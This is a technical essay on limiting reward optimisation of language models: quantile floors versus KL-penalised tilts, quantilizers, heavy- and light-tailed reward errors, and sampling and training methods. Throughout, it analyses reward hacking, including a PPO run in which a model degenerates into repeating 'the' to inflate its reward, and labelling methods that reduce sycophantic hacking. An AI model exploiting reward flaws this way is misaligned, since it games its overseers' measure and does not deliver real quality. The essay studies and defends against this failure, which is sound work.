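Suppose outputs score 0, 5 or 50, with probabilities 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001 under the reference model, and their true values are 0, 5 and 0 respectively. The reward is wrong only for the one output in 10,000 that scores 50 by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

| Distribution | Average reward | Cost (nats) | Score 5 | Score 50 (faulty) | Average true value |
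|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| Floor at 5 | 5.05 | 2.30 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| Tilt, same average reward | 5.05 | 0.52 | 16.6% | 8.4% | 0.83 |
| Tilt, same cost | 16.4 | 2.30 | 14.2% | 31.4% | 0.71 |
| Floor at 50 | 50 | 9.21 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The tilt with the same average reward as the floor at 5 has $\lambda\approx0.138$. Its relative entropy with respect to the reference model is less than a quarter of the floor's, but faulty outputs contribute 4.2 of the 5.05 points of its average reward. Three-quarters of its outputs still score 0. It makes faulty outputs 843 times as common as under the reference model, compared with ten times for the floor at 5.

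Changing the tilt strength does not help. Differentiating the average value under a tilt gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda}[v]=\mathrm{Cov}_{Q_\lambda}(r,v),$$

so a stronger tilt raises the value only while reward and value are positively correlated under the tilt itself. In this example, only outputs that score 5 have any value, so the covariance is $(5-\mathbb{E}[r])\,\mathbb{E}[v]$. The value therefore peaks when the average reward is 5, and no tilt exceeds 0.83. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it keep rising toward 50.

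A developer who knew $g$ could tilt on $g(r)$ instead of $r$. Matching the floor's average value of 4.995 this way takes 2.29 nats of relative entropy, barely less than the floor's 2.30. But the developer needs much less information to use the floor, only that most outputs scoring at least 5 are good. Clipping the reward at 5 before tilting also works, because good and faulty outputs then keep their original odds of 999 to 1.

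### When the floor does worse

The last row of the table shows the effect of setting the floor too high. Any floor above 5 and up to 50 accepts only faulty outputs, so the average value falls from 5.00 to zero. Raising the floor from 5 to 5.1 can therefore turn a nearly ideal constraint into a useless one, whereas the tilts get worse gradually as $\lambda$ increases.

If the reward is right everywhere, so that the top outputs really are worth 50, the tilt is much more efficient. It reaches an average value of 5.05 at a relative entropy of 0.52 nats, while the floor takes 2.30 nats to reach the same average. At 2.30 nats, the tilt's average value is 16.4.

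Between these extremes, the choice depends on how many of the top-scoring outputs are as good as their scores. At an equal relative entropy of 2.30 nats, the tilt has a higher average value than the floor at 5 if outputs that score 50 are worth more than 13.7 on average. They would average 13.7 if about 27% of them were worth 50 and the rest were worth nothing. At equal average rewards, the floor is better unless the top outputs are worth 50 on average. A developer who has never examined an output in the top 0.01% cannot tell which case applies.

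### Quantilizers and hidden costs

The floor has a guarantee that does not require knowing where the reward is wrong. The limit of $1/p_t$ on how much more common it can make a bad output also applies to the average of any nonnegative cost $c(x)$, whether or not the developer has thought of it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[c]=\frac{1}{p_t}\sum_{r(x)\ge t}P(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[c]}{p_t}.$$

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this bound to propose quantilizers, an alternative to AI systems that maximise a score. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions, weighted by their probability under a trusted distribution, such as a model of human behaviour. Its choices follow the conditioned distribution with a quantile floor and $p_t=q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times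 the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If the expected value of every nonnegative cost can rise by a factor of at most $1/q$, then no density ratio can exceed $1/q$, because the cost could be 1 on a single output and 0 elsewhere. Under that cap, we get the highest average reward by multiplying the probabilities of the best outputs by $1/q$ until they sum to 1, which is the same as keeping the top fraction $q$. Conditioning therefore maximizes average reward under a limit on the largest density ratio, just as tilting does under a limit on relative entropy.

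A limit on relative entropy alone gives a much weaker guarantee about rare failures than a floor does. The formula in the section on floors gives the relative entropy needed to reach a given pass rate, and it also applies to a failure rate. Setting that relative entropy equal to the limit gives the highest failure rate the limit allows. The table compares this rate with the bound for a floor passed by one output in ten, with relative entropy at 2.30 nats in both cases.

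| Failure rate under $P$ | Highest rate under the floor | Highest rate within 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 43% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 20% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 13% |

Making a failure a thousand times rarer reduces the floor's bound a thousandfold, but it reduces the KL bound by only a third to a half. KL is better at controlling costs that vary moderately. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that a budget of $K$ nats lets the average of a normally distributed quantity rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under $P$. For 2.30 nats this is about 2.1 standard deviations. For a heavy-tailed cost, KL gives no limit, whereas the floor's factor of $1/p_t$ still applies as long as the average cost under $P$ is finite.

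### Using the bound to choose a floor

If the reward never underrates an output, its overestimate $r-v$ is a nonnegative cost. Let $k$ be the average overestimate under $P$. The average value under the floor is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[r]-\frac{k}{p_t}.$$

A higher floor raises both the first term and the possible loss. In the three-level example, $k=0.005$ because one output in 10,000 is overrated by 50 points. The guarantee is 0.4995 for the reference model, 4.995 for the floor at 5, and zero for the floor at 50. These guarantees equal the actual average values because all the error is in the outputs with the highest score. A developer who knew only $k$ and the reward distribution would therefore choose the right floor.

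Estimating $k$ is harder, because a sample of a thousand reference outputs contains no faulty output about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The guarantee is most useful when the developer has another reason to think the reference model rarely causes serious harm, such as a long history of use.

The essay *when to use quantilization* examines what happens if we change the assumption that hidden effects are only harmful:

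- If no output's hidden loss can exceed a known limit $c$, always returning the output with the highest reward guarantees a value of at least $r_{\max}-c$. This can be better than any floor's guarantee.
- If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no floor that excludes some outputs has a guarantee. Large hidden benefits in the excluded outputs could offset large hidden losses in the rest, so that the average under $P$ looks harmless. Only the reference model itself keeps both.

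MIRI notes a related weakness in quantilizers, which can do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose the hidden benefits and harms of the reference model's outputs each average 100, so they cancel on average. Conditioning on a reward threshold that a tenth of outputs pass could raise the average harm to 1,000 and reduce the average benefit to zero.

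Applying the same floor repeatedly can also weaken the bound on harm. If a developer applies it to ten successive outputs and their harms add up, the total expected harm still rises by a factor of at most 10. But some harms depend on a combination of outputs, such as ten harmless-looking pieces of code that form a malicious program. The density ratio for a sequence of ten outputs can be as high as $10^{10}$, so the bound for such harms is almost useless. Imposing one floor on the whole sequence restores the factor of 10, but the developer must then select among complete sequences.

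### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The quantilizer bound limits the harm from a moderate floor but says little about very high ones. Kwa and colleagues study the limit as optimisation becomes stronger. They write the reward as $r=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ an error, and assume that the two are independent. Three of their theorems then show how the tails determine the outcome:

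- **Theorem 4 (tilting, light-tailed error).** If $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, the average value under the tilt grows without limit as the penalty coefficient goes to zero.
- **Theorem 5 (conditioning, heavy-tailed error).** If $X$ is heavy-tailed and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value under the conditioned distribution returns to the reference average as the floor rises.
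- **Theorem 6 (conditioning, light-tailed error).** If the tail of $X$ shrinks faster than every exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit as the floor rises.

The last step of the printed proof of Theorem 4 is circular, but we can give a short direct argument because $V$ and $X$ are independent. Since $e^{\lambda r}=e^{\lambda V}e^{\lambda X}$, tilting on the reward tilts the value and the error separately, each with the same $\lambda$. The average value is therefore the same as if we had tilted on $V$ alone with that $\lambda$, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ does. Tilting the error only adds to the relative entropy.

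This argument requires the log-moment function to be finite at every $\lambda$, which is a stronger condition than light tails. For example, if the value is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, tilts exist only for $\lambda$ below 1. The average value under such a tilt equals $\lambda$, so it never reaches 1.

The proof of Theorem 6 takes any level $c$ and compares outputs with values below $c$ to outputs with values above $c+1$. The less valuable outputs need an error at least one point larger to reach the same floor. When the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, an extra point of error becomes arbitrarily unlikely as the floor rises, so the share of passing outputs with values below $c$ goes to zero.

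Theorem 5 requires the error to be subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent draws of such an error is very large, almost always one draw is very large and the other is ordinary. The theorem also requires the tail of $V$ to be lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Outputs then pass a very high floor almost entirely because of a huge error. The probability that the error exceeds a very high level hardly changes when that level rises by one point, so passing the floor reveals almost nothing about the value.

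A small example shows both outcomes. Suppose one output in ten has a value of 10 and the rest have a value of 0, so the average value under the reference distribution is 1. The error in the reward is either Pareto with upper tail $u^{-3}$ or exponential with upper tail $e^{-u}$.

| Floor | Outputs that pass, Pareto error | Average value, Pareto error | Average value, exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
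| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 9.33 | 9.43 |
| 11 | 10.1% | 9.93 | 9.996 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 4.71 | 9.996 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1.32 | 9.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001% | 1.03 | 9.996 |

With the Pareto error, a floor at 11 works almost perfectly, with a divergence of 2.30 nats. A floor at 1,000 requires 20.7 nats and undoes nearly all of the improvement, so replacing a mean constraint with a floor does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed error in general. But the tilt cannot be used with this error, and a mean constraint on such a reward can be met, even at a high average, with almost no divergence and almost no change in value. The floor is useful here because a developer can set it at a moderate level.

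*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains these limits with a single number, $\lambda_*$, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. The paper assumes that the value is bounded and the error is independent of it. If two outputs have the same extremely high reward but one is a point less valuable, that one needs an extra point of error, which multiplies its likelihood by $e^{-\lambda_*}$. The values of outputs with extreme rewards therefore follow the reference distribution of $V$ tilted with strength $\lambda_*$.

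For a normal error, $\lambda_*$ is infinite, so the average value approaches the maximum. For an exponential error, $\lambda_*$ is positive and finite, and the average value levels off, as it does at 9.996 in the table. For a heavy-tailed error, $\lambda_*$ is zero, and the average value returns to that of the reference model.

The return can be too slow to matter in practice. In simulations of best-of-$n$ up to $n=512$, Gui and colleagues found that the value clearly declined when the errors came from Student's $t$-distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom give a heavier tail. The distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is also heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the value was still rising at $n=512$.

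### Errors that depend on the value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, the error averages zero at every value and is always light-tailed, but optimisation still fails. The value is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the floor rises, a large error becomes far more likely than a large value, so nearly all passing outputs have values between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limiting average value as 0, but it is 1, because among these outputs those with higher values need less error to pass, and this advantage grows with the floor. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without limit.

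Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors whose standard deviation depends on the value. As selection becomes stronger, the average value approaches the value at which the error varies most. If the reward is least reliable for bad outputs, strong selection therefore brings the average value below the reference average. In one set of simulations, the values had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error grew as the value fell. The average value under best-of-$n$ dropped by as much as 1.94 from its peak and ended below the reference average. In one of the failing simulations, the reward still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

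Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against a learned reward model eventually reduces true quality, as judged by a larger reward model. If the learned model's errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, this would not happen. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on true quality, though they also mention that the models in that study may have had heavier tails than open ones.

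### Measurements of reward models

As of 2024, the direct evidence pointed to light tails. Scores were roughly normal for Starling 7B-alpha on ordinary text, and Kwa and colleagues also found roughly normal scores for a smaller open reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Their search for high-scoring strings found nothing that would make the catastrophic case practical. Producing the best string they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35 nats, while conditioning could raise it far more at the same divergence.

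These results concern the reward, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

Kwa and colleagues also ran two experiments with artificially heavy-tailed errors. In simulations of best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 65,536, the value rose steadily when the error was normally distributed. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student's $t$ errors, the value peaked at $n$ between roughly 100 and 1,000 and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, the value never rose noticeably.

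In the other experiment, they trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. A reward model defined the true value, and the error was a heavy-tailed function of how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they were mostly that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The researchers note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

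*Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures the top of the reward distribution more directly, estimating the shape of the tail separately for each prompt from rewards scaled to have a maximum of 1. In that paper, a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum, so the term is not comparable with Kwa and colleagues' use of it. The estimate needs no human labels, but it describes only the scores. The choice of constraint depends on $g$, which also requires true values.

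Gui and colleagues measured $g$ near the top of the reward range for 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, giving 65 model-task pairs. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the average accuracy of all 32 responses. This comparison estimates how much true value improves under a floor that keeps the top eighth of outputs, which corresponds to a relative entropy of 2.08 nats.

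The floor would have reduced accuracy in only six of the 65 pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on these problems peaked at best-of-2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as $n$ exceeded 1, and by best-of-32 it had dropped by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. Starling belongs to the family in which Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so light-tailed scores on general text do not guarantee that high scores are reliable on a particular task.

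Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to decide where to limit $n$ and the other half to test the limit. Low accuracy among the top four responses predicted where a limit would help with an area under the curve of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was nearly as good a predictor, at 0.972. The spread of the top scores was worse than chance, at 0.355. In the six pairs where the top responses were worse than average, limiting $n$ raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, compared with 0.85 points across all 65 pairs.

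The context given to a reward model can matter as much as the model itself. Gui and colleagues scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems with a reward model based on Tulu-3 8B. The top-scoring 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average when the model was given both the question and the answer, but 3.1 points less accurate than average when it was given only the answer. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause the same failure, so the unfamiliar format may have been part of the problem.

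### Where to collect true labels

A reward can be accurate on the reference model's typical outputs and still have errors that a sample misses and optimisation will exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* analyses a model of this problem. Good outputs have a true value of 0 and a reward of 0. Bad outputs have a true value of −1 but a reward of $\gamma>0$, and their total probability under $P$ is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, the reward's mean squared error is 0.004, but a tilt with $\lambda=10$ produces bad outputs 96% of the time. Any reward floor above 0 and up to 1 accepts only bad outputs.

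The paper proposes collecting expert labels for outputs that optimisation is likely to lead to. Its method, envelope sampling, takes a range of rewards close to the current one and samples each output in proportion to the highest probability it would have under a tilt on any of them. In practice, this means drawing from the model tilted on the current reward and favouring its rarer outputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs, each with probability one in a million under $P$, and each label corrects the reward of only the labelled output. If the optimisation is strong enough for the theorem to apply, labelling about 20,000 envelope samples is enough to correct all 1,000 with 95% probability. Labelling 1.8 million reference samples would still leave about 165 uncorrected on average, and a strong enough tilt will concentrate on those. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery by a model,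 labelling envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but labelling reference samples did not.

The amount of preference data also limits how strict a constraint is worth imposing. Aouad and colleagues model the true values of responses as independent normals with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer learns about them from $M$ pairwise comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no method with an average divergence of at most $K$ can raise the average value by more than

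$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the second limit is 6.4 nats. If fewer than one output in 601 passes the floor, the relative entropy exceeds this limit, so in this model the data cannot support any further gain from raising the floor. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted scaling with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true values. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results for both best-of-$n$ and tilting.

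## Sampling from, or training toward, each distribution

A developer can sample from a chosen target distribution by drawing several outputs from the reference model and selecting among them, which takes extra computation on every request. The alternative is to train a new model to imitate the target. This takes the extra computation only once, but the trained model rarely matches the target exactly.

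### Rejection sampling

Sampling from $P_t$ requires only checking whether an output passes. The sampler draws from $P$ until one does, which takes $1/p_t$ draws on average. The KL divergence of $P_t$ from $P$ is $-\log p_t$, so this average equals $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|P)}$. If one output in a thousand passes, the average is 1,000 draws, and about 5% of requests need more than 3,000.

Most systems will limit the number of draws. With a limit of 100 and a pass rate of one in a thousand, about 90% of requests end without a passing output. Returning the best failing output would violate the floor, so the system has to decline those requests.

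*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the general method for sampling from any target $Q$ whose density ratio to $P$ never exceeds some number $M$. The sampler accepts a draw $x$ from $P$ with probability $Q(x)/(M\,P(x))$. The average density ratio under $P$ is 1, so the acceptance rate is $1/M$. For $P_t$, the smallest possible $M$ is $1/p_t$, and with that choice the sampler accepts every passing output.

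For a tilt, the acceptance probability is $e^{\lambda(r-r_{\max})}$, and the expected number of draws is the largest density ratio, $e^{\lambda r_{\max}-\Lambda(\lambda)}$. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 8, the tilt with the same average score as $P_t$ takes 10 draws per output, compared with 2.9 for $P_t$.

A developer who doesn't know $r_{\max}$ has to guess a value $b$. Each point by which $b$ is too high multiplies the expected number of draws by $e^\lambda$. If $b$ is too low, a sampler that always accepts outputs scoring above $b$ draws exactly from the tilt on the clipped reward $\min(r, b)$ instead of the tilt on $r$.

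If the reward has no upper limit, the density ratio of a tilt has none either, and exact rejection from $P$ is impossible. Even when a limit exists, it may be too large to be practical. Drawing from a distribution closer to the target can then help. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, do this for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps. Their method relies on an efficient way to sample tilts on linear functions of the output. For a convex reward that depends on only a few directions in the output space, it works as follows:

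1. Build a function that lies above the reward everywhere, but not far above it, by combining $m$ linear functions.
2. Sample from the tilt on this function, which is a mixture of $m$ linear tilts.
3. Accept each draw with probability $e^{r-G}$, where $G$ is the value of the upper function. This probability is always at least $1/(em)$.

The running time grows exponentially with the number of relevant directions but only polynomially with the size of the output. Without convexity, the problem can be intractable. Earlier work by the same researchers shows, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that for some concave quadratic rewards no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilt even approximately, although the tilt has a simple formula.

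### Importance weights

Importance sampling weights each reference output by $e^{\lambda r}$, the same weighting used to find $\lambda$ in the section on mean constraints. Sampling from these outputs in proportion to their weights gives approximate draws from the tilt. Aouad and colleagues used such weights to approximate tilts in their experiments, with 8,192 reference responses to each of 128 prompts.

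The more unequal the weights, the less information the batch contains about the tilt. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the usual measure is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. It equals the batch size $N$ when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single output has all the weight. As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows, the effective share, which is this number divided by $N$, approaches a limit that depends only on the two distributions. For a tilt the limit is

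$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda r}]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{2\lambda r}]}=e^{2\Lambda(\lambda)-\Lambda(2\lambda)}=e^{-D_2(Q_\lambda\Vert P)},$$

where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. According to *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), an effective share of one half makes a weighted estimate about as good as one from half as many direct draws.

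The same formula gives an effective share of $p_t$ for the conditioned distribution. Passing outputs get equal weight and the rest get zero, so the effective sample size is the number that pass. For any target, the share is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, a bound that *Importance Sampling* (2015) also gives. The conditioned distribution attains this bound, but a tilt's share can be far below it.

| Target | Relative entropy (nats) | Draws per output, exact rejection | Effective share of a large batch |
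|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, 10% pass under $P$: conditioned | 2.30 | 10 | 10% |
| Same reward: tilt to 90% | 1.76 | 9 | 12% |
| Normal reward: floor at 2 | 3.78 | 44 | 2.3% |
| Normal reward: tilt, same average | 2.82 | impossible | 0.36% |
| Exponential reward: floor at 3 | 3.00 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Exponential reward: tilt to average 1.5 | 0.09 | impossible | 75% |
| Exponential reward: tilt to average 4 | 1.61 | impossible | 0% |

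With the normal reward, 1,000 reference outputs contain about 23 draws from $P_t$ but are equivalent to fewer than four from the tilt, even though the tilt has the smaller relative entropy. With the exponential reward, the effective share falls to zero once the target average reaches 2, where the relative entropy is only 0.31 nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a similar case in rare-event simulation, where the relative entropy is finite but the estimate has infinite mean squared error.

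Sampling is still useful when the limiting share is zero, but it improves slowly with more draws. For the tilt with average 4, the effective sample size grows roughly as the square root of $N$, so a hundred times as many draws increase it only about tenfold.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient. This result is a common guide to the required batch size, but it gives only an order of magnitude and can be misleading when the log density ratio varies widely. For the exponential tilt with average 4, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is only 5. The highest of five reference scores is typically around 1.6, but two-thirds of the tilt's outputs score above that. Even among 10,000 reference outputs, the highest score is typically around 9.2, and a tenth of the tilt's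 outputs score above it.

### Signs of an unreliable batch

The section on existence described two warning signs: an estimate of $\lambda$ that drifts as the batch grows, and a weighted average that depends on a few outputs. But a batch that contains none of the rare outputs that matter may show neither sign.

This can happen in the earlier example with scores of 0, 5 and 50, where one reference output in 10,000 scores 50 and is faulty. For the tilt with $\lambda=0.138$, the true effective share is 1.4%. A batch of 1,000 usually contains no faulty output, so the effective share appears to be about 93%. If the batch contains exactly one, that output carries nearly half the weight.

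The estimate of $\lambda$ is just as unstable. Suppose the developer wants an average score of 2, which requires $\lambda=0.112$. A typical batch without a faulty output gives an estimate of 0.36, while one with a single faulty output gives about 0.067. If the developer sets the training penalty from the first estimate, with $\beta=1/0.36\approx2.8$, the exact optimum is a model whose outputs are faulty 99.98% of the time.

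Sampling from the optimised model is a better test for this problem than comparing estimates from half the batch and the whole batch. The comparison will miss the problem if the batch contains no faulty output, but any rare outputs that dominate the tilt should be common in samples from the optimised model if training has worked.

### Soft best-of-$n$

Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ outputs from the reference model $P$ and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. With $n=1$, this is the same as sampling from $P$. As $\lambda$ grows with $n$ fixed, it becomes ordinary best-of-$n$, and as $n$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, it approaches the tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the relative entropy between soft best-of-$n$ and the tilt shrinks at a rate of $1/n$, and that this rate is tight.

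A short argument shows how large $n$ must be. Let $S_n$ be the distribution of the returned output. An output with weight $w=e^{\lambda r}$ competes with $n-1$ others, whose total weight averages $(n-1)e^{\Lambda(\lambda)}$. Since $1/(w+s)$ is convex in $s$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac{S_n(x)}{P(x)}\ge\frac{n\,w}{w+(n-1)e^{\Lambda(\lambda)}}.$$

Substituting this into the relative entropy and using Jensen's inequality again, for the logarithm, gives

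$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\Vert S_n)\le\log\left(1+\frac{e^{D_2(Q_\lambda\Vert P)}-1}{n}\right).$$

The approximation is therefore good when $n$ is much larger than the inverse of the effective share. For a pass-or-fail reward with a 10% reference success rate and a tilt that raises it to 90%, that inverse is about 8. Soft best-of-10 succeeds only 60% of the time, because more than a third of its batches contain no success. Soft best-of-100 succeeds about 89% of the time.

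Raising $\lambda$ cannot make up for a small $n$. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) studies image generators that keep several candidates and repeatedly resample them in proportion to $e^{\lambda r}$. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability that every surviving candidate is a copy of the highest-scoring one approaches 1.

A small $n$ also limits how much soft best-of-$n$ can favor any output. It can return an output only if that output is among the $n$ draws, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under $P$. This gives the same guarantee against hidden harms as a floor with $p_t=1/n$, whatever the tilt strength. In the example with faulty outputs, the exact tilt with $\lambda=0.138$ produces them 8.4% of the time, while soft best-of-$n$ with $n=100$ produces them at most 1% of the time.

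One bound on how far soft best-of-$n$ moves from the reference model depends only on $n$ and the range of the reward, and approaches $\lambda$ times that range as $n$ grows. For the tilt from 10% to 90%, this limit is 4.39 nats, while the tilt's actual divergence is 1.76 nats. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) later derived a tighter bound that accounts for the distribution of the reference model's rewards.

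Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a sampler reproduces the tilt, because a sampler can match the tilt's accuracy while returning very different answers. *Uniform Race* (2026), which compares approximate samplers on a set of school mathematics problems, also measures each sampler's total variation distance from the tilt, which limits how much their accuracies can differ.

### The direction of the divergence in training

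For every distribution $Q$, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the relative entropy equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_\lambda)$, with $\lambda=1/\beta$ (see the section on mean constraints). Dymetman uses this identity to show that maximising the penalised reward over any family of models, however restricted, means finding the member $\pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert Q_\lambda)$. The tilt $Q_\lambda$ is therefore the target of standard KL-regularised training.

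The same objective does not work for training toward $P_t$, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert P_t)$ is infinite for any model that can fail to reach the threshold, as every standard language model can. The divergence is infinite whether the model fails 1% or 99% of the time, so training cannot reduce it.

Using a very large $\lambda$ to approximate $P_t$ makes small differences in pass rate outweigh everything else, even though the tilts of a pass-or-fail reward approach $P_t$ as $\lambda$ grows. Dymetman compares two models in the five-output example from the section on floors. One passes 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from $P_t$. The other passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output and has a distance of 0.54. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 15.6, the second model has the higher penalised reward.

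Reversing the arguments gives a usable objective:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\log P_t]-\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\log\pi].$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, so minimising this divergence means maximising the likelihood of samples from $P_t$. To do this, the developer draws outputs from the reference model, discards the failures and fine-tunes on the rest. This common method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that it follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)$. Training toward a tilt in this direction works the same way, except that the developer weights each example by $e^{\lambda r}$.

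At first, each accepted example takes $1/p_t$ draws on average. Khalifa and colleagues reduce this number by switching to the trained model to generate examples whenever it appears closer to the target than the current generator. Importance weights correct for the change. As training proceeds, more of the generated texts pass. Fresh examples also reduce the overfitting that can occur when training repeatedly on one fixed set.

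The objective depends on both the pass rate and the proportions among passing outputs. Let $Z_\pi$ be the model's pass rate and $\pi^+$ the model conditioned on passing. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi^+)-\log Z_\pi.$$

A model that passes 90% of the time and matches the proportions of $P_t$ among passing outputs has a divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)$ of 0.105 nats. A model that always passes but gives a total probability of 0.1% to outputs that make up half of $P_t$ has a divergence of 2.76 nats. For this second model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert P_t)$ is only 0.69 nats. Neglecting half of the good answers therefore raises the divergence far more when $P_t$ is the first argument.

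A developer can also apply rejection sampling to the trained model, which removes the $-\log Z_\pi$ term. Every output then passes the threshold, and the remaining error is the difference in proportions.

The paper on plasticity proposes another objective, the pass rate minus a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi^+)$. This penalty does not depend on failing outputs and does not discourage a higher pass rate. If training could reach every distribution, $P_t$ would be the only optimum for any positive multiple, whereas the optimum under the usual penalty always produces some failures.

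The paper's experiments trained Qwen3 models first on mathematics and then on chat, and measured how much mathematical ability remained. On a scale where 0 is the result of chat training without a penalty and 100 is no loss, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75 with the new penalty. Penalties on correct answers alone gave 73 with the reference model as the first argument and 5 with the trained model as the first argument. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 46, 43 and 4. These results favour putting the reference model first to retain old skills, but they do not measure how close the models came to $P_t$.

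### A model that cannot represent the target

Dymetman illustrates the effect of direction with a model small enough for exact calculation. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens are equal, as nine do. About 35% of the reference model's outputs pass.

In the reference model, the third token can depend on both earlier tokens. The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before, so it cannot represent $P_t$. Dymetman trained it on the penalised reward by gradient ascent, starting from the reference model, at several tilt strengths.

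| $\lambda$ | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

At $\lambda=5$ the model mostly copies the previous token, which guarantees a pass. At larger $\lambda$ it almost always returns the same sequence, so its pass rate is close to 100%, but its total variation distance from $P_t$ is about 0.67. A search over bigram models found one at a distance of about 0.37. Results were similar for eight randomly generated reference models, with an average distance of 0.70 at $\lambda=50$, compared with 0.36 for the best bigram models found.

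The limits of the bigram family do not fully explain the collapse. A bigram model can return 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions and still always pass. This model is closer to $P$ than one that returns only 000, so its penalised reward is higher at every $\lambda$. At $\lambda=100$ the advantage is only about 0.004, and gradient ascent did not find the three-sequence model. Its distance from $P_t$ is about 0.49, which is better than 0.67 but worse than 0.37.

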